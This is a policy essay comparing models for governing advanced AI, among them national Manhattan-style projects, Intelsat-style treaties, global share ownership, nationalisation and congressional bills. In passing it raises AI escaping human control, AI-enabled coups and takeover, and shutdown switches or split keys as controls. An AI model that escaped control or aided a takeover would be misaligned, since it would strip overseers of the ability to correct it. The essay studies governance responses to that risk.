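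Britain still had a claim on uranium ore that the Americans needed. Under a temporary arrangement in 1946, the two countries split new supplies equally, which left Britain with far more than it could use and the American programme short. In January 1948 the United States, Britain and Canada replaced the Quebec Agreement with an arrangement that left out the right of consent, ending the British veto after less than five years. According to Arneson, the United States consistently received most of the available ore from then on, while Britain got information in nine agreed areas and would have liked more. Britain had decided to build its own bomb before the 1948 arrangement, and tested it in 1952.

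### Civilian control at home and a failed plan for international control

In the autumn of 1945 the Truman administration backed a bill that would have let serving officers run the atomic programme. Scientists campaigned against it, and Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead. The act transferred the programme to a commission of five civilians, whom the president chose with the Senate's approval. It also created a joint committee of 18 members of Congress, which the commission had to keep "fully and currently informed". This was much stronger oversight than briefing seven leaders in private. But the act also kept most technical information secret by default, so voters still had little idea what the commission was doing or how many bombs it had.

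In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations. A new authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from the uranium mine to the reactor, and inspect all countries for secret activity. The United States would give up its bombs once this system was working. No country could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

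The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy all atomic bombs first, discuss inspection afterwards, and keep the veto. Baruch's plan would have required Soviet leaders to open their mines and factories to foreigners while only the Americans had bombs, whereas the Soviet plan would have required the Americans to disarm before they could check what the Soviet Union was building. Neither side trusted the other enough to go first. The American navy exploded two bombs in tests in the Pacific that July, during the negotiations, and Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build his own. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could go no further without Soviet agreement.

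Any country with a dominant AI would face the same difficulty. If it promised to share control after all other countries had accepted inspection, they would have to trust that promise while the leading country could most easily break it.

### How the monopoly ended

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date. The bomb was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed that design to Soviet agents while working at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's main laboratory. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. It still had to find uranium and build reactors, which took most of the four years after Nagasaki.

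The monopoly gave the United States less power than one might expect. The country had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948, too few to be sure of defeating a country the size of the Soviet Union. That summer, Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin despite the monopoly. The bomb was decisive against Japan, which was already losing, but it didn't give the United States enough of a lead to disarm every other country.

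### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An atomic bomb can't help design a better bomb, whereas AI might speed up AI research enough to widen its owner's lead. A monopoly on AI could therefore become more powerful than the American atomic monopoly was.

In other ways AI would be harder to monopolise. Only a government at war would have paid for the Manhattan Project, which had no product to sell. Anthropic expected its stock sales in November 2026 to raise more than three times the project's cost in today's money. A government that wanted sole control of AI would have to take it from companies and customers who already have it. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes two experts who point out that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful AI model.

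An AI model is also much easier to copy than an atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union instructions for building the bomb, but it needed factories and rare materials to follow them. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished model and needs only enough computers to run it.

### The 2024 proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in *The Project*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the American government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because officials would come to see superintelligence as a weapon. He thought this was inevitable and, despite the government's faults, better than leaving superintelligence to startups.

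He expects a joint venture between AI developers, cloud companies and the government, on terms like those between the Pentagon and Boeing. He doesn't think the government needs to nationalise the companies outright. The developers would merge "more-or-less" voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

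Aschenbrenner wants a "sane chain of command" for superintelligence, which in his view rules out control by chief executives or nonprofit boards. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the senior officials, so that Congress isn't left uninformed as it was in the 1940s. He leaves open how the other checks and balances would work, and says hardly anyone has tried to figure this out.

The government would keep military uses to itself. Companies could develop civilian products after the most dangerous period, much as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. He also cites nuclear power, a less encouraging example. American companies couldn't own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954, and the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened in 1957, 12 years after Hiroshima. A similar delay with AI would be a much greater loss because the public already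 uses it.

Aschenbrenner proposes a pact with Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies, similar to the Quebec Agreement. Other countries would get peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. He expects the allies to check American power, but Britain's experience suggests that they would need more than a promise. Britain's best leverage was ore that it could hand over only once. Japan and South Korea might do better, because the project would keep needing their chip industries.

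The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) helped bring the idea into official debate with a shorter proposal. It recommends that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Despite the name, the details resemble ordinary defence procurement. The executive branch would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give their supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of almost all others. The recommendation does not cover who would command the finished AGI, or whether citizens and allies could use it.

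The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, complained that the commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". The commission itself described China's progress in AI as mixed and put the United States ahead in AI models, computing power and advanced chips, which lends the complaint some support. The United States may reasonably spend money to keep its lead, but these findings don't show that it needs emergency measures to do so.

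### What the American government had begun by late 2026

Energy secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. That November the White House announced the Genesis Mission, a programme in Wright's department that aims to use AI to double the productivity of science within ten years. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads it, has denied reports that his office is diverting other research money to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

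The Genesis Mission makes the government a customer and coordinator of AI, rather than a rival to the leading developers. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses the grand label "Super Intelligence (SI) for science" for 18 new awards, which brought the first year's total to 297 projects. But the programme relies heavily on technology companies. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others put $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits into its consortium, about 2 per cent of what Anthropic alone expected to raise in November.

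In 2025 Bostrom knew of no national government publicly running a frontier AGI project. There was still no public sign of one in late 2026, when companies made all the leading models, including China's. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore have public AI labs, but none has a model near the top. A secret project is possible, since the United States hid the Manhattan Project. But today it would need a huge number of chips from a few suppliers, and people would notice if its researchers left the leading companies.

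### Public stakes and nationalisation

President Trump has shown more interest in owning part of the AI companies than in running an AI project. In June 2026 he talked about giving Americans a stake in them, and in July OpenAI reportedly offered the government 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion (Techdirt, *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize*, 2026). Trump was asked that autumn about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic and answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

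Ordinary shares of that kind would give the government money but very little control, which would stay with OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's founders. The greater danger is a conflict of interest, because a government that profited from a company's success would have a reason to regulate it leniently or to treat its competitors more harshly.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger stake, with voting rights. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the text of his bill came out in June. The bill would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the largest AI companies' stock. Sanders estimates that the shares would create a fund of nearly $7 trillion, which an independent commission would oversee. The fund would finance direct payments to Americans and programmes such as health care and housing, as Cappelletti (2026) explains in *Bernie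 Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*. The Chinese outlet 华尔街见闻's *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税，设立主权财富基金* (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that the tax would cover AI companies with at least $200 million in annual revenue. The government would have as many directors as the other shareholders and could block decisions that harm the public. There would still be competing companies under this plan, but the government would have directors on all their boards.

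*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes full public ownership if the two companies fail financially. (Nathan Sanders, the second author, is not the senator.) National laboratories supervised by Congress would develop the models. Separate public utilities, often local or regional, would run the computers and sell the service at regulated prices. Schneier and Sanders want the labs to make AI useful and stop pursuing AGI, which is almost the opposite of Aschenbrenner's aim. The financial failure they describe looked unlikely after Anthropic's stock listing in November.

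The journalist Spencer Ackerman would nationalize the AI companies without waiting for a failure. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that oligarchs shouldn't own what he considers a weapon of mass destruction. A few days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) called for the government to seize the companies without rescuing their owners, and suggested paying the owners "$20 and bus fare". Courts would almost certainly demand more, because the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property.

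| Plan | Who would own the AI | Who would be in charge | Who could use it | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's project | Companies and government together | Government officials | The military first, then companies' customers; allies by treaty | Senate confirmation of senior officials; the rest undecided |
| The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's programme | Companies under federal contract | The executive branch, through the contracts | Left open | Congress, through its control of funding |
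| Bernie Sanders's fund | Half the public, half existing shareholders | Boards split equally between the two | The companies' customers | An independent commission, and directors who can block harmful decisions |
| Schneier and Sanders' national labs | The public | Public managers | The general public, through utilities | Congress and price regulators |
| Genesis Mission (already running) | Companies keep the models they contribute | The Energy Department | Scientists on its projects | The department, and Congress through its budget |

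Only Aschenbrenner's plan gives allies a clear role. Aschenbrenner and the commission mainly fear that China will win, while the two Sanderses and Ackerman mainly fear the companies' owners.

### Would elected control be safer?

Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Aschenbrenner argues that courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American armed forces for centuries, whereas OpenAI's special board failed the first time it was tested. He adds that nobody tries to restrain the government's use of nuclear weapons by giving companies nuclear weapons too.

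The Manhattan Project weakens this argument. Roosevelt won the 1944 election while voters and nearly all of Congress knew nothing about his most important weapons program. Proper oversight came only with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a year after the bombs were dropped on Japan. An AGI project would need something like the act's joint congressional committee before it started, since it might be too late to add one afterwards.

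Nuclear command isn't a very reassuring model either, because the president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement. Gibbons notes that members of Congress have proposed limits on this power and that most Americans are uncomfortable with it. She thinks the comparison is useful mainly as a warning against leaving such decisions to one person, and she applies that warning to the heads of AI companies, who can decide alone to release a dangerous model. Giving the president control of their AI would still leave the decision to one person unless the law also required someone else's consent.

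An AGI could also help a president in ways a bomb can't. Bostrom warns that it could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work, and so make a coup easier. Aschenbrenner relies on officers to refuse illegal orders, but they may be a much weaker check if AI does their jobs. A secret project would be especially dangerous if its AI could replace the people who might expose it.

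Adam Thierer objects to government control on broader grounds in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control or public ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs. This pattern is a good reason to examine such calls closely, but it doesn't show that they are always wrong. The government took ownership of atomic technology, and few people now wish it had left atomic bombs to the market.

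### Security and secrecy

Supporters of a national project say that companies can't keep their models safe from foreign spies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping theft by a determined state may be impossible without government help.

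The government could give that help without taking over. Government control also doesn't guarantee success. Secrecy kept the Manhattan Project hidden from Congress and the public better than from the Soviet Union. The army guarded Los Alamos, censored its mail and restricted what its staff could discuss, but Fuchs still gave the Soviets the design.

Stricter security would also make outside oversight harder. Aschenbrenner wants researchers to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Those rules would help protect the model from theft, but they would also make it harder for an engineer to warn a journalist or a senator that the project was breaking the law. The 1946 arrangement is a partial solution, because the joint committee's members could learn secrets kept from the public.

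### Would rivals race or attack?

A national project would stop American developers from racing one another, but it would also remove competitors that could expose its misconduct. More worryingly, it could prompt other countries to start their own projects. After Hiroshima, Stalin made a Soviet bomb an urgent priority, and even Britain, a close ally, built its own when the Americans stopped sharing nuclear research.

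Countries excluded from an American project might try to stop it. Bostrom points out that about 96 per cent of the world's people would have no vote in it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) says other governments could threaten, among other things, to withhold chips or chipmaking machines, launch cyberattacks or strike data centres. It favours a coalition of democracies, but concedes that a purely American project might be less bureaucratic and easier to secure.

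In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) argue against a Manhattan Project for AI mainly because rivals might sabotage it. They think it is wrong to assume that rivals would accept either permanent American dominance or the risk that the Americans lose control of their AI. China, they argue, would have strong reasons to prevent both. It could start with spying and covert sabotage of training runs, and go as far as bombing data centres, which are too large and use too much power to hide.

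They expect this threat to deter every major power from bidding for dominance, much as the fear of retaliation deters nuclear war, and they call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They want the United States to prepare to sabotage rivals' projects too, keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, and compete with China in making chips and using AI.

The Soviet Union never attacked the American bomb plants, but it had no good way to do so in the 1940s, whereas China could reach a data centre with a cyberattack. The theory's assumption that rivals would know when to act is weaker. If progress came mainly from better algorithms, China might not see a breakthrough in time, or might attack over one that hadn't happened. Sabotage could also lead to war, and if the project kept copies of its work elsewhere, an attack might delay it by only a few weeks.

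The argument also applies to private companies. If OpenAI or Anthropic were about to gain a decisive lead, China would have much the same reason to attack, especially if it expected the American government to take over the AI. A national project would still make an attack more likely in one respect, because announcing a new Manhattan Project tells rivals that the government is building a weapon, whereas a company can plausibly say that it wants to sell software.

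## Shared ownership: Intelsat and open sale of shares

A country that owned part of an American AI project and had a say in running it would have less reason to sabotage it. Governments could own such a project together under a treaty, or a company could sell shares to anyone in the world. The main precedent for a treaty is Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Bostrom has made the most detailed case for selling shares.

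### Why the United States shared its satellites

The United States could have launched the satellites alone. MacAskill and Hadshar explain in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that the country was far ahead in the technology, faced little pressure from allies to share, and consulted none of them before committing itself.

Its motives were mostly political. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the country could win the space race. They suggested a moon landing and a global satellite network. A network that reached poor countries would spread American culture and help keep them from becoming communist, but it would be much less effective as propaganda if Washington imposed it. The Americans also needed other countries to host ground stations and reserve radio frequencies.

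The government also wanted to prevent a private monopoly. AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, was planning its own satellites. Its design needed expensive ground stations, and most of its traffic was with Europe, so it had little reason to serve poor countries. In 1962 Congress created another company, COMSAT, and told it to build a global system with other nations. The president appointed three of COMSAT's 15 directors.

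The allies signed a temporary agreement two years later. The United States kept the talks small and avoided the United Nations, partly because it expected developing countries to demand one vote each.

### How Intelsat's members voted

Each Intelsat member had a quota, which set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. Quotas depended on each country's expected use of the system, estimated from its long-distance telephone traffic. The count included long domestic calls, such as those between Hawaii and the mainland, which raised the American figure.

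The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave the United States a quota of 61 per cent, Britain 8.4 per cent, and France and West Germany 6.1 per cent each. Later members could hold at most 17 per cent between them, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion to accommodate them. The American quota could therefore fall no lower than about 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83).

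Ordinary questions needed only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. On 14 subjects, including the type of satellite, budgets, prices, large contracts and launches, it also needed 12.5 percentage points of the vote from other members. Britain and France together had enough, but Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5, so the Europeans could block a decision if they all opposed it.

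The Europeans could block some decisions for only 60 days. If the members had not agreed by then on a budget item, a contract, a launch or the type of satellite for global coverage, the requirement fell from 12.5 points to 8.5, exactly what Canada, Australia and Japan had combined. The Europeans could still refuse a change in prices indefinitely. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

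The Americans also kept some of the technology to themselves. Members could freely use inventions that came out of Intelsat's contracts, but the treaty made an exception for rockets, which can carry nuclear warheads as well as satellites. A similar exception would be harder to make for AGI, because the same model could help a company write software and an army attack computers.

The allies accepted these terms because the United States promised to renegotiate them. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973. *Article IX*, the Japanese space agency JAXA's copy of the agreement's voting rules, shows that each member's votes still depended on its use of the system, but no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the total. A substantive decision needed either four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however few votes they held. The United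 States could no longer pass such a decision alone, and it needed the support of three other governors to be sure of blocking one.

Intelsat reached every inhabited continent in 1969 and had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. It later lost much of its business to regional satellites and undersea cables, and became a private company in 2001. Its members could switch to comparable services, which they couldn't have done if it had owned a dominant AI.

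The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat partly because everyone had expected its lead to shrink. It cared most about the early decisions, such as which satellites to build. Forethought acknowledges that an American lead in AGI might grow instead, which would make the United States less willing to accept a smaller say later.

### An Intelsat for AGI

In a January 2026 Forethought note, MacAskill set out a detailed plan for an AGI project modelled on Intelsat. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share secret intelligence, and the other four are important to making advanced chips. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join later.

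The shares would go to four groups:

- **The United States** would get 52 per cent.
- **The other eight founders** would get 15 per cent between them.
- **All countries in good standing** would get 10 per cent, half of it divided equally among countries and half by population.
- **Later members, companies and individuals** could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, but only countries would have votes.

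The project would hire one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Member countries would agree not to train a model using more than 10²⁷ calculations without the project's permission. If a nonmember country kept to the same limit and didn't attack members, it could buy access to the models the project released, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Any other nonmember would lose all trade in AI.

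This would deliberately create a monopoly. MacAskill wants one so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it. But other countries would have to stop their own most advanced work and trust the project to keep its promises, as with the Baruch Plan for atomic energy.

### What the other members could decide

With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could settle ordinary matters alone, but major decisions would need two-thirds. These include which company builds the AI, what limits to put on the document that guides its behaviour, when to release a model or its weights, and whether a country is in good standing.

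The United States and the eight other founders would together have 67 per cent of the votes, barely more than two-thirds. If one of the eight refused to support a release, the United States would probably need votes from countries outside the founding group. Those countries could hold up to 33 per cent, enough for the United States to reach two-thirds without any of the eight. The eight could therefore stop the United States from releasing a model they considered dangerous only if enough of those countries also refused. They also could not release a model against the wishes of the United States, because all the other members together would have at most 48 per cent.

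Selling shares without votes creates a loophole. If companies and individuals bought 22 of the 23 per cent on sale, only 78 per cent of the shares would carry votes. The United States would hold exactly two-thirds of those with its 52 per cent, enough to make major decisions alone if the project counted only votes that someone could cast.

MacAskill's summary of the plan includes a rule that would prevent this by also requiring six of the nine founders to agree to any major decision. But his draft treaty leaves that rule out. Anyone who adopted the plan would need to restore it, because it would protect the smaller founders even if buyers without votes bought most of the shares on sale.

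| | Intelsat, 1964 terms | Intelsat, 1973 terms | MacAskill's AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 61% at first, never below 50.6% | At most 40% | 52% |
| Can the United States make ordinary decisions alone? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can it make major decisions alone? | No | No | No, if six founders must agree |
| Can it block a decision alone? | Yes | No, it needs three other governors | Yes |

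Votes would matter little if the United States took over the project once it had AGI. MacAskill would therefore put half the data centres in other founding countries and give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut the computers down. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them so that only six founders acting together could unlock them. This would protect stored weights well, but a computer has to decrypt a model to run it, so a government with soldiers in the building might copy the model while it was in use.

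In Forethought's newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept shared switches. Each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. This would be easier to negotiate, but it would leave the American chips running.

Like Intelsat's first agreement, the treaty would be temporary. Members would have to replace it within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. By then the United States might be much stronger than when it signed, and it could veto any replacement that reduced its share.

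### MacAskill's doubts, and the CERN alternative

MacAskill calls his support for the project tentative and has no plans to develop the idea further. He worries that several governments would make slow or poor decisions, that nobody has run anything quite like this before, and that well-regulated private companies might concentrate power less than the project would. He also concedes that such a small group of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends the arrangement as possibly the only feasible way to give more than one country a real say.

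He has become more hesitant about the plan since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven only by better software would be fairly mild, which makes it less likely that one developer will leave all the others behind. He also thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to solve alignment, which makes it less important to stop them from racing. Both changes weaken the case for deliberately creating a monopoly.

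Other proposals take CERN, the European physics laboratory, as their model. CERN's member countries fund and run its particle accelerator together, and each has one vote regardless of how much it contributes. An AGI project run this way could treat countries more equally than one in which the United States starts with a majority. Bostrom thinks such a project might be fairer than a national one and more acceptable to several great powers.

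But CERN does basic physics and has few secrets to keep. Bostrom points out that a similar AGI project would employ staff from many countries, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, and would have to stop any of them from stealing a model before it was safe to release. It would need a lot of public money and might be too slow to keep up with companies. It also wouldn't be a monopoly unless every capable country agreed to shut down its own projects, and Bostrom sees little political will for that.

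### Selling shares to the world

Intelsat eventually moved from government ownership to the stock market, where its shares traded between 2013 and 2020. Bostrom's Open Global Investment model would start with share ownership. One or more companies would build AGI, people and governments around the world could buy shares in them, and the host country would regulate the companies. He says this is close to how things already work.

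In the one-company version, the host government would help a single firm get far ahead, for example by making it harder for competitors to buy chips. Investors from rival powers such as China could buy shares in the firm, perhaps up to a limit of 20 per cent per country. Charities could buy shares on behalf of people too poor to invest. The government would promise not to nationalise the firm, and the firm would put some of its data centres abroad to make seizure harder.

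In the several-company version, the firms compete without special help. An investor who didn't know which would win could buy shares in all of them. Bostrom doesn't choose between the versions. He expects competition to bring faster progress and lower prices if AGI is much like other technologies. But a single firm might be better if AGI could escape human control, because the firm could pause development.

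The choice between one company and several matters more than some summaries of the model suggest. Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, rates concentration of power as "low" in the one-company version and "very low" in the several-company version, based partly on Bostrom's views and partly on Algon's own. The "low" rating is hard to accept, because if a government helped one company defeat its competitors, customers would have nowhere else to go, however many people owned the company's shares.

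Bostrom hopes that shared ownership would make rivals less hostile. A Chinese fund with a large stake would lose money if China bombed the company's data centres, and rich Americans with shares would oppose nationalisation. He accepts that shared ownership isn't enough to make China give up its own AI, especially since the United States could refuse to export the best models, but he thinks it might make China's effort less urgent.

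### What the inequality figures measure

Bostrom also argues that selling shares would spread influence more evenly than an American government project would. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything).

Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population. Suppose each has an equal share of the government's project and nobody else has any. If we line up the world's people from those with least to those with most and plot their running total, the line stays at zero for the first 95.8 per cent. It then climbs straight to the top over the last 4.2 per cent. The area under it is a triangle of 0.5 × 0.042 × 1, or 0.021. The Gini coefficient is 1 minus twice that area:

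1 − 0.042 = 0.958, or about 0.96.

Bostrom estimates that the Gini coefficient for world share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. Nobody has measured it directly, so he starts from a figure of about 0.89 for all wealth and raises it a little because shares are more concentrated than other assets. By this measure, selling shares distributes ownership more equally than national ownership does.

His figure for the American project is also generous, because ordinary citizens would not all have equal influence. Other governments would tax the gains of shareholders living in their countries, which would spread some of the money further.

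But the Gini coefficient is a poor guide to how much the largest owners hold. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's people, so if each had an equal share, the 1 per cent of the world's people with the largest holdings would own about 24 per cent of the project. The richest 1 per cent own almost half of the world's wealth, and probably a larger part of its shares. Selling shares spreads ownership to more people, which lowers the coefficient, but it gives the top 1 per cent much more than equal American ownership would.

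The figures for shares also measure ownership, and a company can give some shares far more votes than others. Suppose a company issued Bostrom's three classes of stock in these numbers:

| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Part of all shares | Part of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 million | 1 | 90.8% | 32.1% |
| B | 90 million | 10 | 9.1% | 32.1% |
| C | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.1% | 35.7% |

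The C holders own a thousandth of the company but have more than a third of the votes. If everyone voted, they would need allies to win. But many small shareholders never vote, and if half the A and B votes went unused, the C holders would win by 1,000 million to 900 million.

Bostrom suggests that anyone could buy A shares, while only citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI could buy the other two classes. People in a country that rejected the rules could then buy every A share and still have less than a third of the votes. Founders might get some of the C shares.

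We can work out a Gini coefficient for votes as well. Suppose a handful of founders hold all the C shares, and the other votes are as unequal as world share ownership, at about 0.91. If the founders have a fraction s of the votes, the coefficient is

1 − (1 − s)(1 − 0.91).

When s is 0.357, this comes to 0.94, still slightly better than the American project. Giving a few people over a third of the votes barely changes the coefficient, so it is a poor guide to who controls a company.

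### Wealth and voice

The most obvious objection to selling shares is that rich people and rich countries would buy most of the influence. Bostrom agrees this is unfair but compares it with the realistic alternatives. A farmer in Malawi would have no vote in an American government project and no claim on a private company's profits. Under Bostrom's model, the farmer's government, church or pension fund could at least buy shares.

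Poor countries couldn't buy many shares. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it listed, according to press estimates, so 1 per cent of the company would cost $15 billion, more than many poor countries' governments spend in a year. A treaty can give countries votes without asking them to pay. MacAskill's plan divides 5 per cent of the shares equally among countries in good standing, though each would get only about 0.03 per cent.

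The fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies because they manage so many people's savings. Bostrom compares them to elected representatives, who also decide on behalf of others. The comparison is weak in one respect, because savers count in proportion to their money and people without savings don't count at all.

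Other critics object to who would profit. Algon reports that Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argued that the model would reward founders and early investors for making a catastrophe more likely. In the original comment, posted under Bostrom's paper, Dai describes turning down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion. By the time the company went public, it was worth about 1,500 times as much.

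Bostrom replied that these people had invested under the existing rules, and that it might be wrong to punish them afterwards. He would accept higher taxes on enormous gains, such as an extra 10 per cent on incomes above $1 trillion, but not rates close to 100 per cent. His reply is reasonable as a matter of law, but such a tax would reduce the founders' fortunes without reducing their voting power.

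### Whether owners could keep what they bought

Foreign investors would have to trust the host government not to take the company. Bostrom thinks American property law deserves more trust than a treaty. Congress can override a treaty with a later law, and foreigners then have no remedy in American courts. But the constitutional right to compensation for seized property covers foreigners too.

One of Bostrom's examples shows the limits of this protection. In an 1868 treaty, the United States promised the Sioux exclusive rights to the Black Hills of South Dakota. Miners found gold there, and the army seized the land in 1876 and 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that this was an illegal taking and that the Sioux were due about $100 million. They have refused the money because they want the land back. The treaty failed to protect them, as Bostrom argues, but under property law they could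 get only compensation, a century late. Foreign shareholders in a seized AI company might also be compensated with money when they wanted a say over the AI.

A government can also stop foreign shareholders from using a company's AI without taking their shares. When American officials barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026, no shares changed hands. An investor in London would have kept a claim on the profits but lost access to the models.

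Bostrom also suggests physical protection. Several countries could each hold a digital key, and the data centres would run only while enough of them kept sending a signal. If any 10 of 15 keys were enough, no single country could stop the company, but six together could. This resembles MacAskill's shared switches and would meet the same American resistance.

Readers also asked whether the model could work in China, where the state has much more power over companies and investors have weaker rights. Bostrom answered that this makes the model less likely to be adopted there, but no less desirable if it were. That is true, but investors would still have good legal protection mainly in countries that are already friendly to the United States.

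### Decisions in a crisis

If AI went from human level to far beyond it within months, shareholders would have little influence. Companies usually hold one general meeting a year, and new regulations can take more than a year. Bostrom compares this to a military campaign, in which commanders have to use their own judgement. He concludes that the outcome would depend heavily on the character and competence of the few people in charge at the time.

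Bostrom would deal with this by bringing the company and the government closer together. Senior officials could meet the company's managers regularly or work inside it. The government could also enter a formal partnership with the company. This might help the government respond in time, but closer ties would give foreign investors less protection, and he accepts that they would need extra safeguards.

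Some readers complained that the model doesn't deal with an AI that tries to take over, or with a company that uses its AI to do so. Bostrom replied that an AI takeover is a danger under any form of ownership. He relies on two vetoes to stop a reckless company, one held by the company itself and one by the host government, whereas a government project has only one veto.

Two vetoes are better than one if the people who hold them are independent. The second would add little if a president and a chief executive wanted the same thing, or if the president could threaten to ruin the company for refusing. Both veto holders would also be in the same country. Under MacAskill's plan, four foreign governments could stop the release of a dangerous model by withholding consent, even though they might take weeks to reach an agreement, provided the treaty included the founders' rule.

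### Anthropic's shareholders

A commenter on Bostrom's paper thought requiring AI companies to list on the stock market would be an important step towards the model. Anthropic listed voluntarily in November 2026. Ordinary investors can now own part of a leading AI developer, but its founders' special share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote. The founders could therefore outvote a fund that bought all 980 million shares on sale, for about $81 billion.

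Bostrom anticipated that founders might want special classes of stock before they would accept public investors, though he hoped that both profits and votes would be widely spread. Anthropic's listing spreads profits much more than votes. Putting its founders' 50.1 per cent into the formula for votes, with the same assumption about everyone else, gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.955. That is almost the same as for a project in which every American has an equal vote, although at Anthropic four founders can direct the deciding share.

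Shares with so few votes can still do some of what Bostrom wants. Their owners benefit if AI makes the company rich, and they have a reason to oppose its seizure or destruction. But the owners can't stop the company from releasing a model or force it to sell to their country.

Under the one-company version, the company would need a government's help to become a monopoly, so the government could demand more equal votes in return. Competing companies have less reason to offer more equal votes, since Anthropic found buyers for shares that carry almost no say in the company.

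## Inspectors, release permits and published model weights

A government can restrain an AI company without owning any of it. It can send in inspectors, require a permit for each new model or fine the company for hiding accidents. A company can also keep the same owners and share its AI more widely by publishing its model weights for anyone to download. In either case, the same people still run the company and decide what to build next.

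### Three proposals in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate the most capable AI models, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

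The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Under the July text, developers would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and tell the regulator about serious safety incidents. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including from internal use (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

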